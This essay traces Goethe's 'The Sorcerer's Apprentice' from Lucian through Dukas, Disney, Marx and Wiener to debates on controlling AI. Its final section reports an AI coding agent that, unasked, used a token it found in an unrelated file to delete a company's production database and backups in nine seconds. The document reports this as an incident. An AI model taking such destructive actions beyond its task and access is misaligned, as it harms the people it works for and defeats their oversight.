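# Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" as a parable about powerful tools released without mastery

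## The poem, its ancient source and its later versions

"The Sorcerer's Apprentice" ("Der Zauberlehrling") is a 1797 ballad by the German poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe. An apprentice magician, alone in his master's house, brings a broom to life and sends it to the river for water. He then finds that he has forgotten the word that stops it, and the house floods until the master comes home. Goethe took the story from a Greek satire of the second century. Many people now know it from Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940), in which Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice to music by the French composer Paul Dukas.

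Writers on industry, computing and artificial intelligence have used the story as a parable about powerful tools, to argue about who can control them and what mastery takes. Mastery here means being able to start a process, foresee what it will do, steer it and stop it, and the apprentice can only start it. But the versions differ on details that matter to these arguments: why the apprentice wanted the water, whether he ever knew how to stop the broom, whether he was watching while it worked, and what the master did to him afterwards. A writer who cites Goethe but is remembering Disney's version can easily draw a lesson from a detail that isn't in the poem.

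### Goethe's ballad

German literary historians call 1797 the *Balladenjahr*, the year of ballads, because Goethe and his friend Friedrich Schiller wrote many of their best-known ballads within a few months that year. Maiwald and Drummer (2007), in *Medienverbund als Unterrichtsprodukt*, treat the year as the high point of the two poets' partnership. Schiller printed the ballads in the 1798 volume of the *Musen-Almanach*, the literary annual he edited.

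"Der Zauberlehrling" has 14 stanzas, which alternate between eight lines and six. The apprentice speaks all of them except the last. There is no narrator, so the reader learns about the broom from the apprentice, who is first delighted with it and then terrified of it.

Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling* begins with the apprentice pleased that the old master has gone away for once. Now the master's spirits are to live by the apprentice's will as well. He has noted the master's words, actions and customary procedure, and he intends to work wonders. In the first six-line stanza he casts his spell, commanding water to flow "zum Zwecke" (to the purpose) and pour out in a full gush for the bath. He tells an old broom to put on rags, stand on two legs, have a head on top and hurry off with the water pot. Then he repeats the spell word for word.

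The broom runs to the river and back as quick as lightning. By its second trip the basin is swelling and every bowl is full. The apprentice tells it to stop because he has enough water, but in the same stanza he realises that he has forgotten the word that turns it back into an ordinary broom. In this report, "the stopping word" means both that word and, more broadly, any dependable way of halting a process. As the broom keeps fetching water, the apprentice wants to seize it, accuses it of spite and takes fright at its face and its glances, although it has only carried water. By now streams are running over every threshold. He threatens the broom with a hatchet, waits for it to come back with its load, and splits it in two.

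The apprentice's relief lasts a few lines. Both halves of the broom stand up as servants ready for work and run off. As the hall and the steps get wetter, he calls for his master, who arrives at once. The apprentice confesses that he cannot get rid of the spirits he called, which in Goethe's standard text reads "Die ich rief, die Geister, / Werd ich nun nicht los". Germans still use a shortened form of the line, "Die Geister, die ich rief", of anyone who has summoned help and lost control of it. The poem ends with the master sending the brooms into the corner.

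Retellings of this plot often add a chore. In a concert note at Audience Access, the sorcerer leaves a lazy apprentice to clean. In the Hollywood Bowl's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* the broom does "the apprentice's chore", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari's retelling includes chores too. None of this is in the German, where Goethe mentions no instruction from the master. The water is for a bath, though he does not say whose. An apprentice in such a house would probably have had water to carry, but the only long-standing servant in the poem is the broom ("Bist schon lange Knecht gewesen"). The apprentice says in the first stanza that he wants to do wonders too, so his fault is closer to ambition than to idleness.

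When the apprentice cries "Hab ich doch das Wort vergessen" ("I have forgotten the word"), he implies that he once knew how to stop the broom. Goethe plays on the verb *merken*, which means both to notice and to keep in mind. The apprentice uses it first to boast that he has memorized his master's words, and again when he notices that he has forgotten one. He seems to have learned the spell by watching, and we have only his own account of what he learned. He may never have known it well, but he believed he knew the whole procedure when he began.

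The apprentice may have come within a few syllables of the word that stops the broom. He describes it as the word that makes the broom what it has been ("gewesen"). Later he shouts at the broom, calling it the stick it has been ("Stock, der du gewesen"), and orders it to stand still. The master's command also uses "gewesen", in the phrase "Seid's gewesen", roughly "be what you were". Goethe never identifies the stopping word, so the apprentice came this close only if it is somewhere in that command.

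The master neither punishes the apprentice nor speaks to him. In the six closing lines he gives the brooms an order and then a reason: only the old master calls them out as spirits, and for his purpose. This restricts the magic to one person but does not reject it. The master is using it as he speaks and evidently expects to use it again. His "zu seinem Zwecke" ("for his purpose") also echoes the "zum Zwecke" of the apprentice's spell, so the poem closes with a dispute over whose purpose the spirits serve.

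English versions tend to lose part of this. Richard Stokes's translation, which often accompanies Carl Loewe's setting of the ballad, has "Only your old master can call you forth" and omits the purpose. The critic Michael Steinberg keeps both parts in a 1993 programme note, which the Boston Symphony Orchestra reprints as *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. He writes that the master alone will summon these spirits, and for his own purposes. Goethe does not address whether those purposes are good.

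### Lucian's tall tale

Goethe's source was a dialogue by Lucian of Samosata, a Syrian-born satirist who wrote in Greek. In the German schoolbook *Balladen*, Albus infers that Goethe must have known it through Christoph Martin Wieland's translation. The inference is easy to accept, since Wieland was Goethe's neighbour in Weimar.

In Lucian's dialogue *Philopseudes*, or "Lover of Lies" (*Philopseudes sive incredulus*, Harmon's translation of 1921), the story is told by Eucrates, a rich old man recalling his youth in Egypt. On a boat up the Nile, he met Pancrates, a temple scribe who rode on crocodiles and had reportedly spent twenty-three years underground learning magic from the goddess Isis. Pancrates persuaded him to leave his servants in Memphis, saying they would have plenty of people to wait on them. At each stop, Pancrates dressed the bar of a door, a broom or a pestle in clothes and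 said a spell that made it look like a man to everyone else. It drew water, bought provisions and cooked. When Pancrates had finished with it, he said another spell that turned it back into what it had been.

Pancrates shared everything with his companion Eucrates except this spell, so Eucrates hid in a dark place and overheard it. It was three syllables long. The next day, while Pancrates was away on business in the square, Eucrates dressed the pestle, said the syllables and told it to carry water. When it had filled the jar, he told it to stop and be a pestle again, but it kept carrying water until the house was full. Afraid that Pancrates would come back and be angry, Eucrates cut the pestle in two with an axe and found that he had two servants. Pancrates came back angry, turned both pieces into wood and then left without warning, leaving Eucrates without a teacher.

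Much of Goethe's plot, including the axe, is already in Lucian's story, but the pupil's knowledge is different. Eucrates had stolen only the first of two spells. He knew the second existed because he had seen Pancrates use it to undo the first, yet he went ahead with only a plain order to stop. Lucian jokes about the missing spell when one of the guests, the Stoic philosopher Deinomachus, asks whether Eucrates can still turn a pestle into a man. Eucrates replies that he can do only half of it, because he could never turn it back and the house would have to flood.

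In Lucian, the tale is part of a comic dialogue rather than a caution about magic. Ogden, in *The Love of Wisdom and the Love of Lies*, reads the dialogue as a parody of Plato's *Symposium*. Philosophers of several schools sit round Eucrates, who has gout, and try to convince a sceptic named Tychiades that magic works and ghosts are real. They tell nine tales between them, and Tychiades answers with one of his own. Eucrates tells the apprentice story, the last that anyone finishes, after claiming to have seen the goddess Hecate, half a furlong tall, with dogs bigger than Indian elephants. Ogden thinks Eucrates is probably the "Lover of Lies" of the dialogue's title.

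Tychiades answers the pestle story by asking whether these old men will never stop telling "such buncombe", begs them at least to spare the two boys in the room, and soon walks out. Harland, in *Egyptian wisdom*, takes the whole Egyptian episode as a likely spoof of the familiar story in which a young man travels abroad to learn the secrets of foreign sages. Ogden suggests further jokes in the details. The name Pancrates may mean "All-Crates", after the Cynic philosopher Crates, and the pestle may recall a Cynic anecdote. The satire is clear without these readings, because a credulous man tells the story to other credulous men and disgusts the one sensible person in the room. At the end of the dialogue, Tychiades recommends truth and sound reason as the antidote to such tales, although by then he half thinks he is seeing ghosts himself.

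### Two folk variants

Stories about a pupil who can start a spell but not stop it also appear well outside this line of descent. The folklorist Jack Zipes classes Goethe's ballad as a tale of the humiliated apprentice. Two other such tales are useful for comparison because the blame lies in a different place in each.

The Sañjīva Jātaka is one of the Buddhist stories about the Buddha's earlier lives. In the version at Ancient Buddhist Texts, *Ja 150 Sañjīvajātaka*, the future Buddha is a famous teacher in Benares with five hundred pupils. He teaches one of them, Sañjīva, the spell for raising the dead but not the counter-charm. While gathering wood with the other pupils, Sañjīva finds a dead tiger and says he will revive it. They tell him he can't, but he does. According to the summary in the Association for Insight Meditation's *Sañjīva Jātaka (No.150)*, the tiger kills him at once and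 falls down dead again.

The story's traditional moral is about keeping bad company. The verse attached to it in Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Story about the Brahmin Youth Sañjīva* warns that whoever favours bad people and mixes with them makes fodder of himself. The Buddha tells the story with reference to King Ajātasattu, who had taken up with the wicked monk Devadatta. The tiger stands for bad company, and the missing counter-charm is only part of the plot. A modern reader will instead see a lesson about half-knowledge, and perhaps about a teacher who hands out half a technique.

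"The Master and His Pupil", which Joseph Jacobs included in *English Fairy Tales* (1890), is closer to Goethe's poem. A learned man owns a book that gives him power over demons, and one day he goes out and leaves it unlocked. His foolish pupil reads from it, and Beelzebub appears and threatens to strangle him unless he gives the demon a task. The pupil, who wanted no work done, tells him to water a flower. Beelzebub keeps watering it as the room fills. The master remembers the book, hurries home and sends the demon away. The pupil is ignorant and unlucky, but the master made the first mistake by leaving the book unlocked.

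### Dukas and Disney

A hundred years after Goethe wrote the ballad, Dukas turned it into an orchestral piece of about ten minutes, *L'Apprenti sorcier*, subtitled "scherzo after a ballad by Goethe". He conducted the first performance in Paris on 18 May 1897. According to Bru Zane Mediabase's *L'Apprenti sorcier* (2023), the audience was lukewarm, perhaps because the city was still in shock from a fire two weeks earlier, and the piece succeeded only when the Orchestre Lamoureux performed it in February 1899.

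Critics of the day disagreed about how closely Dukas's music followed Goethe's ballad. Decroix (2021), in *Éléments pour une analyse comparative de la forme musicale*, quotes one who admired its prodigious fidelity to the text and another who thought it represented anything you like except the ballad. The first critic was right at least about the plot. Dukas printed a French prose translation by Henri Blaze de Bury at the front of the score, and it includes the bath, the forgotten word and the broom split in two. It gives the apprentice no chore, and the master does not scold him.

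Blaze de Bury altered the last line in his French translation, where the old master brings the brooms to life only to make them serve his designs. In Goethe's line, with the commas as printed, "only" restricts who may call the spirits, so the French loses the claim that nobody but the master may do it.

Dukas's own changes are in the music. Decroix identifies five themes, for magic, the incantation, the broom, the water and the apprentice, and shows how they break up, speed up and pile on top of one another as the apprentice loses control. The first build-up takes 578 bars and ends with the blow of the axe. After a short calm, the broom's theme starts again and soon overlaps with itself in canon, and the second build-up peaks after only 309 bars. The full orchestra then plays the incantation again as the master returns.

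Dukas then goes beyond Goethe's poem. The slow music of the opening returns, now with a melancholy line for solo viola, and seems about to fade into silence when the first notes of the broom's theme burst out, fast and very loud, in the last two bars. Decroix hears a hint that the master has not entirely tamed the broom, while Steinberg hears a reminder that the piece is a scherzo, or joke. It is hard to settle the point from music without words, and Disney later used those two bars in a third way.

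Disney came to the story through Dukas. Christopher Finch's *The Art of Walt Disney* (1973) explains that in 1938 Mickey Mouse was losing ground to Donald Duck, and that Disney planned this film as Mickey's comeback. It was to be a single short, but the conductor Leopold Stokowski proposed a series of films set to classical music, and, as the Walt Disney Family Museum's *Fantasia in Eight Parts* relates, the plan grew into *Fantasia*. The animators gave Mickey a larger head and a pear-shaped body, which made him, as YourClassical (2015) puts it, "more akin to a human child", though Goethe doesn't give the apprentice's age.

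The music critic Deems Taylor introduces the segment on screen. A blog essay, *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2014), quotes his remark that the story goes back "almost 2,000 years", which is slightly earlier than Lucian. Taylor then explains that the master had told the apprentice to carry water, and that the apprentice forgot the formula for stopping the broomstick. The film therefore includes both the assigned chore and Goethe's forgotten word from the start.

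The sequence has no dialogue. According to Disney Theme Parks Wiki, it opens with the sorcerer, Yen Sid ("Disney" spelled backwards), working at his magic while Mickey does the chores. Yen Sid goes to bed and leaves his pointed hat behind. Mickey puts it on, brings the broom to life, shows it how to fill the vat he was supposed to fill himself, and settles into the master's chair. He falls asleep and dreams of commanding the stars and the sea. When he wakes, the room is under water and the broom won't obey him. He chops it to splinters, but each splinter grows into a new broom with two buckets, and Mickey ends up afloat on the master's book of spells, turning the pages for a remedy. Despite what Taylor has said, he looks more like a pupil who never learned the word to stop the broom than one who has forgotten it. Yen Sid comes down the stairs and parts the waters. He glares at Mickey, takes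 back the hat and the broom, and swats him with the broom in the last two bars of Dukas's music.

Of these changes, the sleep probably matters most to anyone who wants to argue from the story. Goethe's apprentice is awake throughout. He sees that the basin is full on the second trip and gives the order to stop at the right moment, but he has no means of enforcing it. Mickey's flood is partly the result of neglect, so the natural moral of the film is that somebody should have kept watch. The swat has a similar effect because it treats the affair as childish mischief that a parent puts right, whereas Goethe's poem ends without a word from the master to the apprentice.

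The axe also has a different effect in *Fantasia*. It turns one water-carrier into two in Lucian, Goethe and Dukas, but in the film one broom becomes an army, and the harder Mickey chops, the more brooms there are. Writers who describe the brooms multiplying without limit are recalling the film.

| Version | Why the pupil starts it | Why he cannot stop it | What he tries | What the master does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
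| Lucian, 2nd century | To try a spell he has overheard | He never heard the second spell | An axe, which makes two servants | Undoes the magic in anger and leaves for good |
| Sañjīva Jātaka | To show off to fellow pupils | His teacher never taught him the counter-charm | Nothing; the tiger kills him at once | Plays no part |
| Goethe, 1797 | To work wonders; the water is for a bath | He has forgotten the word | A hatchet, which makes two brooms | Orders the brooms into the corner and does not address the apprentice |
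| "The Master and His Pupil", 1890 | He reads from the book, and the demon demands a task | He does not know how to send the demon away | Nothing that works | Remembers the unlocked book, returns and dismisses the demon |
| Dukas, 1897 | As in Goethe | As in Goethe | As in Goethe | Ends the spell, though the broom's theme stirs once more |
| *Fantasia*, 1940 | To get out of carrying water | He has forgotten the formula, according to Taylor; on screen he searches a book for it | An axe, which makes a broom of every splinter | Parts the flood, glares and swats him |

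## How a comic ballad came to be read as a warning about machines

The servant in "Der Zauberlehrling" is a household broom, not a machine, and the apprentice moves it with a spell. Goethe names no target in the poem, so scholars have looked for one in what he was writing and worrying about in the 1790s.

### What Goethe may have been aiming at

The reading that relies least on evidence outside the poem is that the apprentice thinks too much of himself. He boasts in the first stanza, and a German school worksheet prints the ballad under the question "Mut oder Übermut?" (courage or presumption?). Few people would dispute this reading, but it leaves open what kind of overreaching Goethe had in mind.

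One reading is that the apprentice stands for literary and artistic imitators. Bazarkaya and Kalemci (2021), in *Dilettanten, Geisterbeschwörer und die Sorge vor einer Revolution*, compare the ballad with an essay on dilettantism that Goethe and Schiller drafted in 1799 and never finished. The two poets defined a dilettante as a lover of the arts who wants to practise them as well as look and enjoy. He skips the knowledge he needs and mistakes the strength of his feelings for ability, as if he could produce a flower from its scent. He ends up copying what he admires, and Goethe and Schiller concluded that all dilettantes are plagiarists. The apprentice fits this description well, since he has memorised another man's words and believes that repeating them makes him a magician.

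The essay was written two years after the poem, so it can show how Goethe thought about incompetence but not that he wrote the ballad to illustrate it. The essay says that a true artist serves only the work, while a dilettante always has some side purpose. Bazarkaya and Kalemci argue that the apprentice's side purpose is the thrill of command, but they press this point too hard, because he also wants to fill a bath.

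The political reading starts from Goethe's hostility to the French Revolution. Most German intellectuals welcomed the Revolution at first, but Goethe criticised it very early, as Literaturwissenschaft-online's *Revolutionsdichtungen* (2023) explains, and kept asking how Germany could avoid a similar upheaval. Bazarkaya and Kalemci connect this to the ballad through Giuseppe Balsamo, a Sicilian impostor who called himself Count Cagliostro and toured Europe as a magician and summoner of spirits. Goethe believed that such charlatans had helped to weaken the French monarchy. He went to Palermo to investigate Cagliostro's family tree and portrayed him in the comedy *Der Groß-Cophta* as Count Rostro, who sits enthroned while noble followers kneel to him.

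Bazarkaya and Kalemci read the apprentice as another usurper. In their reading, he sounds like an agitator promising freedom when he tells the broom that it has been a servant long enough, and his splitting of the broom represents the revolution destroying its own supporters. They add that Schiller used a fire in "Das Lied von der Glocke" ("The Song of the Bell") much as Goethe used the flood, to represent revolution as an elemental force that nobody can control.

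Goethe's politics are well documented, but the detailed parallels are weaker. The apprentice next orders the broom to fulfil his will, so he is offering it a new master rather than freedom. Bazarkaya and Kalemci also write that neither Rostro nor the apprentice has real magical powers, but the apprentice does make the broom get up and walk to the river.

Goethe may have written the poem as a comedy with no particular target. He took the plot from a satire in which an old man tells the story and it is presented as nonsense. He limited the damage to a wet house, gave the apprentice short, breathless lines, and let the master put everything right without punishing anyone. A comic reading is compatible with the others, and even Bazarkaya and Kalemci call the apprentice a laughable figure. The readings about presumption and imitation fit the words of the poem best, and the one about revolution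 fits Goethe's preoccupations in those years, but none of these readings involves technology.

### What Goethe wrote about machines and speed

Goethe wrote about machinery elsewhere, and journalists who want to present him as a prophet of the computer age have plenty to quote. The quotations come from several works spread over more than thirty years, and most are much later than the ballad.

The exception is an essay Goethe wrote in 1797, the same year as the ballad, but never published. He first called it "Art and Industry" and later "Art and Craftsmanship". An article at Worldcrunch, which applies the essay to AI, quotes his description of a great art factory that would mechanically reproduce any painting, using a process any child could learn. He thought machines and the factory system were advancing with "unstoppable force" and would flood the world with pretty, short-lived things, and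 that a purely mechanical artist's thousandth work would be the same as the first.

If Goethe had machines in mind when he wrote the ballad, this essay is the best evidence, because its tireless process, flood and many copies resemble the ballad's. But he worried about what mass production would do to taste and to the standing of true artists. Unlike the apprentice, the owner of his art factory could presumably stop it whenever he liked. The essay has more in common with the fragment on dilettantism, where the problem is also copying that passes for art.

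Writers also often cite a comparison from Goethe's autobiography, *Dichtung und Wahrheit* (*Poetry and Truth*), which he began to publish in 1811. He was complaining about books he had read when young that explained nature mechanistically, and he said that reading them felt like walking among the countless moving spools and looms of a large factory (quoted in Meyer-Abich and Matussek, 1993, *Skepsis und Utopie*).

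By the 1820s Goethe was writing about actual machines and how they sped up life. In a letter of 6 June 1825 to his friend the composer Carl Friedrich Zelter, printed in *Goethe's Letters to Zelter*, he remarked that "wealth and rapidity are what the world admires" and listed railways, quick mails and steamships among the things educated people were striving for. He expected this to produce mediocrity, with young people excited too early and then carried off in the whirl of the time.

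In another, unsent letter of 1825, Goethe coined the word *veloziferisch* for this haste. The Common Reader's *Accelerationists?* explains it as a compound of the Italian for speed and the German for Lucifer. Norton (2021) reports in *Veloziferisch (Velociferian)* that the word reached the public four years later, in the second edition of the novel *Wilhelm Meisters Wanderjahre* (*Wilhelm Meister's Journeyman Years*). According to Norton, Goethe uses reflections at the end of the novel's second book to lament an age that "lets nothing ripen" and in which people use up each day as it comes.

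Goethe's best-known sentence about steam engines comes from the same reflections. He writes that nobody can now quiet the steam engines, and that the same is true of the moral world, where a young man has to face brisk trade, rustling paper money and debts run up to pay other debts. Worldcrunch wrongly assigns the sentence to *Wilhelm Meister's Apprenticeship*, an earlier novel published in 1795 and 1796, which would mean Goethe was worrying about unstoppable engines just before he wrote the ballad. He published the sentence in 1829, when he was nearly eighty. It is the closest he came to describing machinery in terms that suit the apprentice, though even here the engine is mainly a comparison for commerce and credit.

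The *Wanderjahre* also treats the subject more directly. Susanne, who lives among hand-weavers in the mountains, sees the machines spreading and can think of only two responses, both sad. She can adopt the new methods and hasten her neighbours' ruin, or she can emigrate overseas in the hope of better luck. Meyer-Abich and Matussek point out that the novel offers no workable third option. Susanne's problem is different from the apprentice's, and arguably harder, because she understands the machines, and knowing how to stop one would not help her while her competitors kept theirs running.

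Goethe was not always gloomy about machines. In 1831 he added verses to a poem in praise of the steam engine, professing delight at how part and whole turn together in the loveliest union. Meyer-Abich and Matussek read this delight as ironic. That September he told Zelter that the second part of *Faust* was complete. Near its end, the aged Faust is pushing through a vast project to reclaim land from the sea, using any coercion that will speed it up, and he does not realise that the workmen he hears are digging his grave. In his study of the play, Jaeger dwells on the victims of this colonisation, including a wanderer whom Mephisto and his men strike down and burn together with the couple who once saved his life. Writers who cite Goethe to warn about large-scale engineering would do better to use these scenes than the ballad.

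### The sorcerer in the *Communist Manifesto*

The ballad acquired an industrial meaning in 1848, sixteen years after Goethe's death. In *The Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels compare modern bourgeois society to a sorcerer who is "no longer able to control the powers of the nether world" that his spells have called up. They do not mention Goethe, but their German word for the sorcerer, *Hexenmeister*, is the one Goethe's apprentice uses for his master in the poem's first line. Suvin and Angenot (2021), in *The Implicit of the Manifested*, regard the source as clear.

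The powers of the nether world are what Marx and Engels call productive forces, meaning the machines, techniques and organised labour a society uses to make things. Shortly before the comparison, they list what the bourgeoisie has created in barely a century, including steam navigation, railways, the electric telegraph, chemistry applied to farming and "whole populations conjured out of the ground". In their theory, these forces come into conflict with the rules of ownership under which people use them. Feudal ownership, with its guilds and lords, once suited the productive forces of its day, then held them back, and finally gave way. Marx and Engels argue that the same is now happening to bourgeois ownership.

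As evidence, Marx and Engels point to the commercial crises that kept returning, each more threatening than the last. The *Manifesto* describes the effects of a crisis more fully than its cause, but the process runs roughly as follows. Each manufacturer produces for profit without knowing what the others will bring to market. As they all install better machinery, they produce more than customers can afford. Prices fall, factories close, and workers who lose their wages buy even less. Marx and Engels write that society is suddenly as poor as if there had been a famine or a war, because there is "too much industry, too much commerce".

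The ballad fits best here, because the apprentice ordered the water and it ruins the house only because it keeps coming. Manufacturers respond by destroying part of the productive forces, conquering new markets and exploiting the old ones more thoroughly. These remedies resemble the hatchet because, in the *Manifesto*'s account, they prepare a larger crisis.

Marx and Engels differ from Goethe's master on what should happen next. He sends the brooms back to the corner, but they don't want to give up railways and steam power. They think bourgeois ownership has become too narrow to contain the wealth it has produced, so they want to change who owns the productive forces. Anyone who cites the passage as an early protest against technology has misread it.

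Marx and Engels left out the apprentice and wrote about a sorcerer, who has no master above him. Suvin and Angenot suggest that one could read Goethe's apprentice as the presumptuous bourgeoisie and his master as the aristocracy, which is still there to repair the damage. By 1848 the bourgeoisie was itself the master, and no older authority would step in to help. The change also removes the excuse of ignorance. Goethe's apprentice loses control because he has forgotten a word, which he could learn again, but this sorcerer loses control even though he knows his craft, so more training would not save him.

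In *Dark mirror*, a review of S. S. Prawer's book on Marx and literature, Farmer (2012) writes that if the master has lost control, we must infer that the bourgeoisie's apprentice has the power to tame the magic. This apprentice would be the working class. The inference fits the politics of the *Manifesto* but not its imagery, in which the workers are the bourgeoisie's gravediggers rather than its apprentices. Suvin and Angenot identify the disorder that the sorcerer wants to halt with the workers' uprising. In the passage, however, the powers are productive forces, and the workers appear a little later, as the men who will turn the bourgeoisie's own weapons against it.

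The choice of a magician was also a taunt. Suvin and Angenot trace the "spectre of communism" in the *Manifesto*'s opening to German ruling-class propaganda of the 1840s, and Marx and Engels answered this ghost story about communists with a tale of sorcery about their opponents. In a 1982 passage reproduced in The Charnel-House's *Capitalism and bourgeoisie* (2015), the critic Marshall Berman notes that the bourgeoisie liked to think of itself as rational and enlightened, so calling its members sorcerers pointed to depths they denied. Berman also cites the populations "conjured" out of the ground, but that word comes from the 1888 English version, and in the German they are stamped out of the ground.

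Later readers have tended to restore the apprentice to the story. The Charnel-House, a Marxist blog, calls Goethe's ballad probably the best allegory of Marx's idea of capitalism and illustrates it with *Fantasia*. In this reading, the enchanted brooms stand for automatic machines and the overflowing basins for overproduction. The comparison works well enough, except that the film keeps the master's return, which Marx and Engels had taken out.

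### From quotation to proverb

German and French speakers took different expressions from the story. The German phrase "Die Geister, die ich rief" is the apprentice's own confession, so anyone who quotes it, even to mock somebody else, speaks as the person who did the summoning. The French expression "apprenti sorcier" names a type of person, usually somebody other than the speaker, who sets off events that he cannot then control.

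Neither phrase refers specifically to machines. Distributors gave the title *Die Geister, die ich rief …* to the German release of *Scrooged* (1988), an American comedy in which ghosts visit a television executive. The joke depends on *Geister* meaning both spirits and ghosts, and on the audience knowing the line. In July 1938, two years before *Fantasia*, the French writer Georges Bataille published "L'Apprenti sorcier" in the *Nouvelle Revue Française*, an essay about the loss of myth and community in modern life.

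The technological reading has nevertheless become a standard one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener brought the story into discussions of computers after the Second World War. German-speaking pupils can now learn this reading along with the poem. The educational publisher Levrai asks pupils in a worksheet whether the ballad is still topical and gives them words for the answer, including "technical", "science" and "responsibility", while the schoolbook by Albus sets the poem beside the Chernobyl disaster. Pupils who learn the poem this way could easily suppose that Goethe had reactors or laboratories, or their 1797 equivalents, in mind.

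In recent years writers have applied the story to AI for different purposes. During the Hollywood strikes of 2023, an essayist in the Claremont Review of Books used a line of Goethe's as the title of a piece defending actors and screenwriters against replacement. The essayist compared the fear that AI is already out of control to Disney's hundreds of brooms, and advised against ever plugging in a machine that was conscious but had no conscience. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Metzger, who heads an institute that advises ministries and nonprofits, repeats the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist's use of the story to warn that a helpful servant may become our master. He also credits Lucian with the lesson that only a master should call up powerful spirits, but that lesson comes from Goethe's ending, not Lucian's. Harari draws a political lesson, that people should build institutions that can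 restrain AI instead of waiting for a sorcerer to rescue them.

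## Starting a process faster than anyone can stop it

Norbert Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice mainly to make an argument about time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can be open to human criticism in principle and still act so fast that the criticism comes too late. Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The paper, which *Science* published in May 1960, was a version of a lecture he gave in Chicago the previous December on what automation might do to society.

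### Wiener's argument

Wiener disputed the common reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, which people took to mean that its makers can step in and change its course at any time. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers by going back over its past games and adjusting the weight it gave to such things as the value of a piece. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

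Wiener granted that people might sooner or later understand any machine they could build, but understanding it might take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, or longer than any given number of generations. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operator. Wiener compared the operator to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can react. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes one second to react covers about 28 metres before touching the brake.

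Controlling a process requires knowing what it is doing as well as having a way to stop it. Wiener wrote that "human action is a feedback action", meaning that people compare what has happened with what they wanted and then correct the difference. His example of what happens without feedback was locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and the nerves that drive them may be sound. The patient cannot stand up because he gets no signal from his muscles and tendons about his position or whether he is about to fall.

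In *Cybernetics*, Wiener describes such a patient more fully. He walks with his eyes fixed on his legs because sight has to replace the missing signal, and he falls over if someone blindfolds him. Wiener compares him to a railway signalman, who cannot assume that a signal has moved because he pulled the lever, since snow may have bent the arm. Each signal and switch therefore has a device that reports its actual position back to the tower.

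In the *Science* article, the fable comes straight after the ataxia patient. Wiener tells it in one sentence, in which the boy nearly drowns, then adds that if the boy had had to search his master's spell books for the right charm, he might have drowned before he found it. In this version, the remedy is in the house and the boy can read it, but finding it might take too long to save him.

Wiener added the library to the story, although Mickey Mouse leafs through a spell book in *Fantasia*. The ballad illustrates only half of the argument, because Goethe's apprentice knows when the broom should stop and lacks only the means to stop it. The other half is illustrated by the ataxia patient, who is able to act but lacks the signal to guide the action.

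Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could presumably have shut the factory at any time, but he didn't know that he should.

The factory doesn't have to be unusually fast, either. In *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017), the journalist Doug Hill takes speed to be Wiener's most basic reason for expecting people to lose control of their machines, and much of Wiener's article supports him. The bottle example suggests a slightly different view, that a machine is too fast only relative to the time its owner needs to respond. Wiener came close to this near the end of his article, where he wrote that man and machine work on separate time scales that "do not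 gear together without serious difficulties". He added that the same trouble arises whichever of the two is slower.

### Rate and delay

A simple formula shows how speed and delay combine. It is an illustration and does not come from Wiener:

*excess = rate of output × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)*

The excess is whatever the process produces after it should have stopped. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and the three delays add up to 180 days, roughly Wiener's six months. The owner is left with 1.8 million bottles that nobody wants. A process a thousand times faster, with the same delay, would leave him with 1.8 billion. To keep the excess down to 1.8 million, he would have to notice, decide and act within about four hours and twenty minutes.

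The delays add up, and a better off switch shortens only the last one. If the owner takes 170 days to notice the glut, nine to decide and one to shut the factory down, an instant switch prevents only 10,000 of the 1.8 million surplus bottles. Counting unsold stock weekly cuts the time to notice to seven days and the surplus to 170,000 bottles.

Wiener made the same point in a chapter he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961. He had often heard that learning machines pose no new danger because "we can turn them off when we feel like it". He replied that to turn a machine off effectively, we need to know whether the danger point has come, and that having built the machine doesn't guarantee we will know. The speed of digital computers makes this harder, since people need time to notice signs of danger and think them through.

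The formula assumes a steady rate, but the apprentice's hatchet doubles it. It also treats every surplus bottle as equally harmful, although the first few thousand only take up storage space and the last few thousand may ruin the owner. Finally, it assumes that the process is still running when someone tries to stop it. Many computer processes finish before then, in which case the excess is everything that could be lost.

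### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its live database in this way on 24 April 2026. It was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test version of the software that customers don't use, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the company's cloud host, Railway. It needed a token, a kind of digital key, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token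 to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed data to be deleted. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Within nine seconds, the company had lost its live database and the backups, which were stored on the same volume.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken only nine seconds. When customers arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours.

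Crane wrote his account before he knew whether Railway could recover the data, which it did. Railway keeps a second set of backups offsite for disasters, and Abdelwahab reports in the host's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer has all its data back. The restoration took less than an hour once the chief executive stepped in, according to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, which also mentions the sorcerer's apprentice, the security writers Schneier and Raghavan (2026) say that the agent deleted the database "along with all of its backups". That overstates the loss, because the offsite copies survived.

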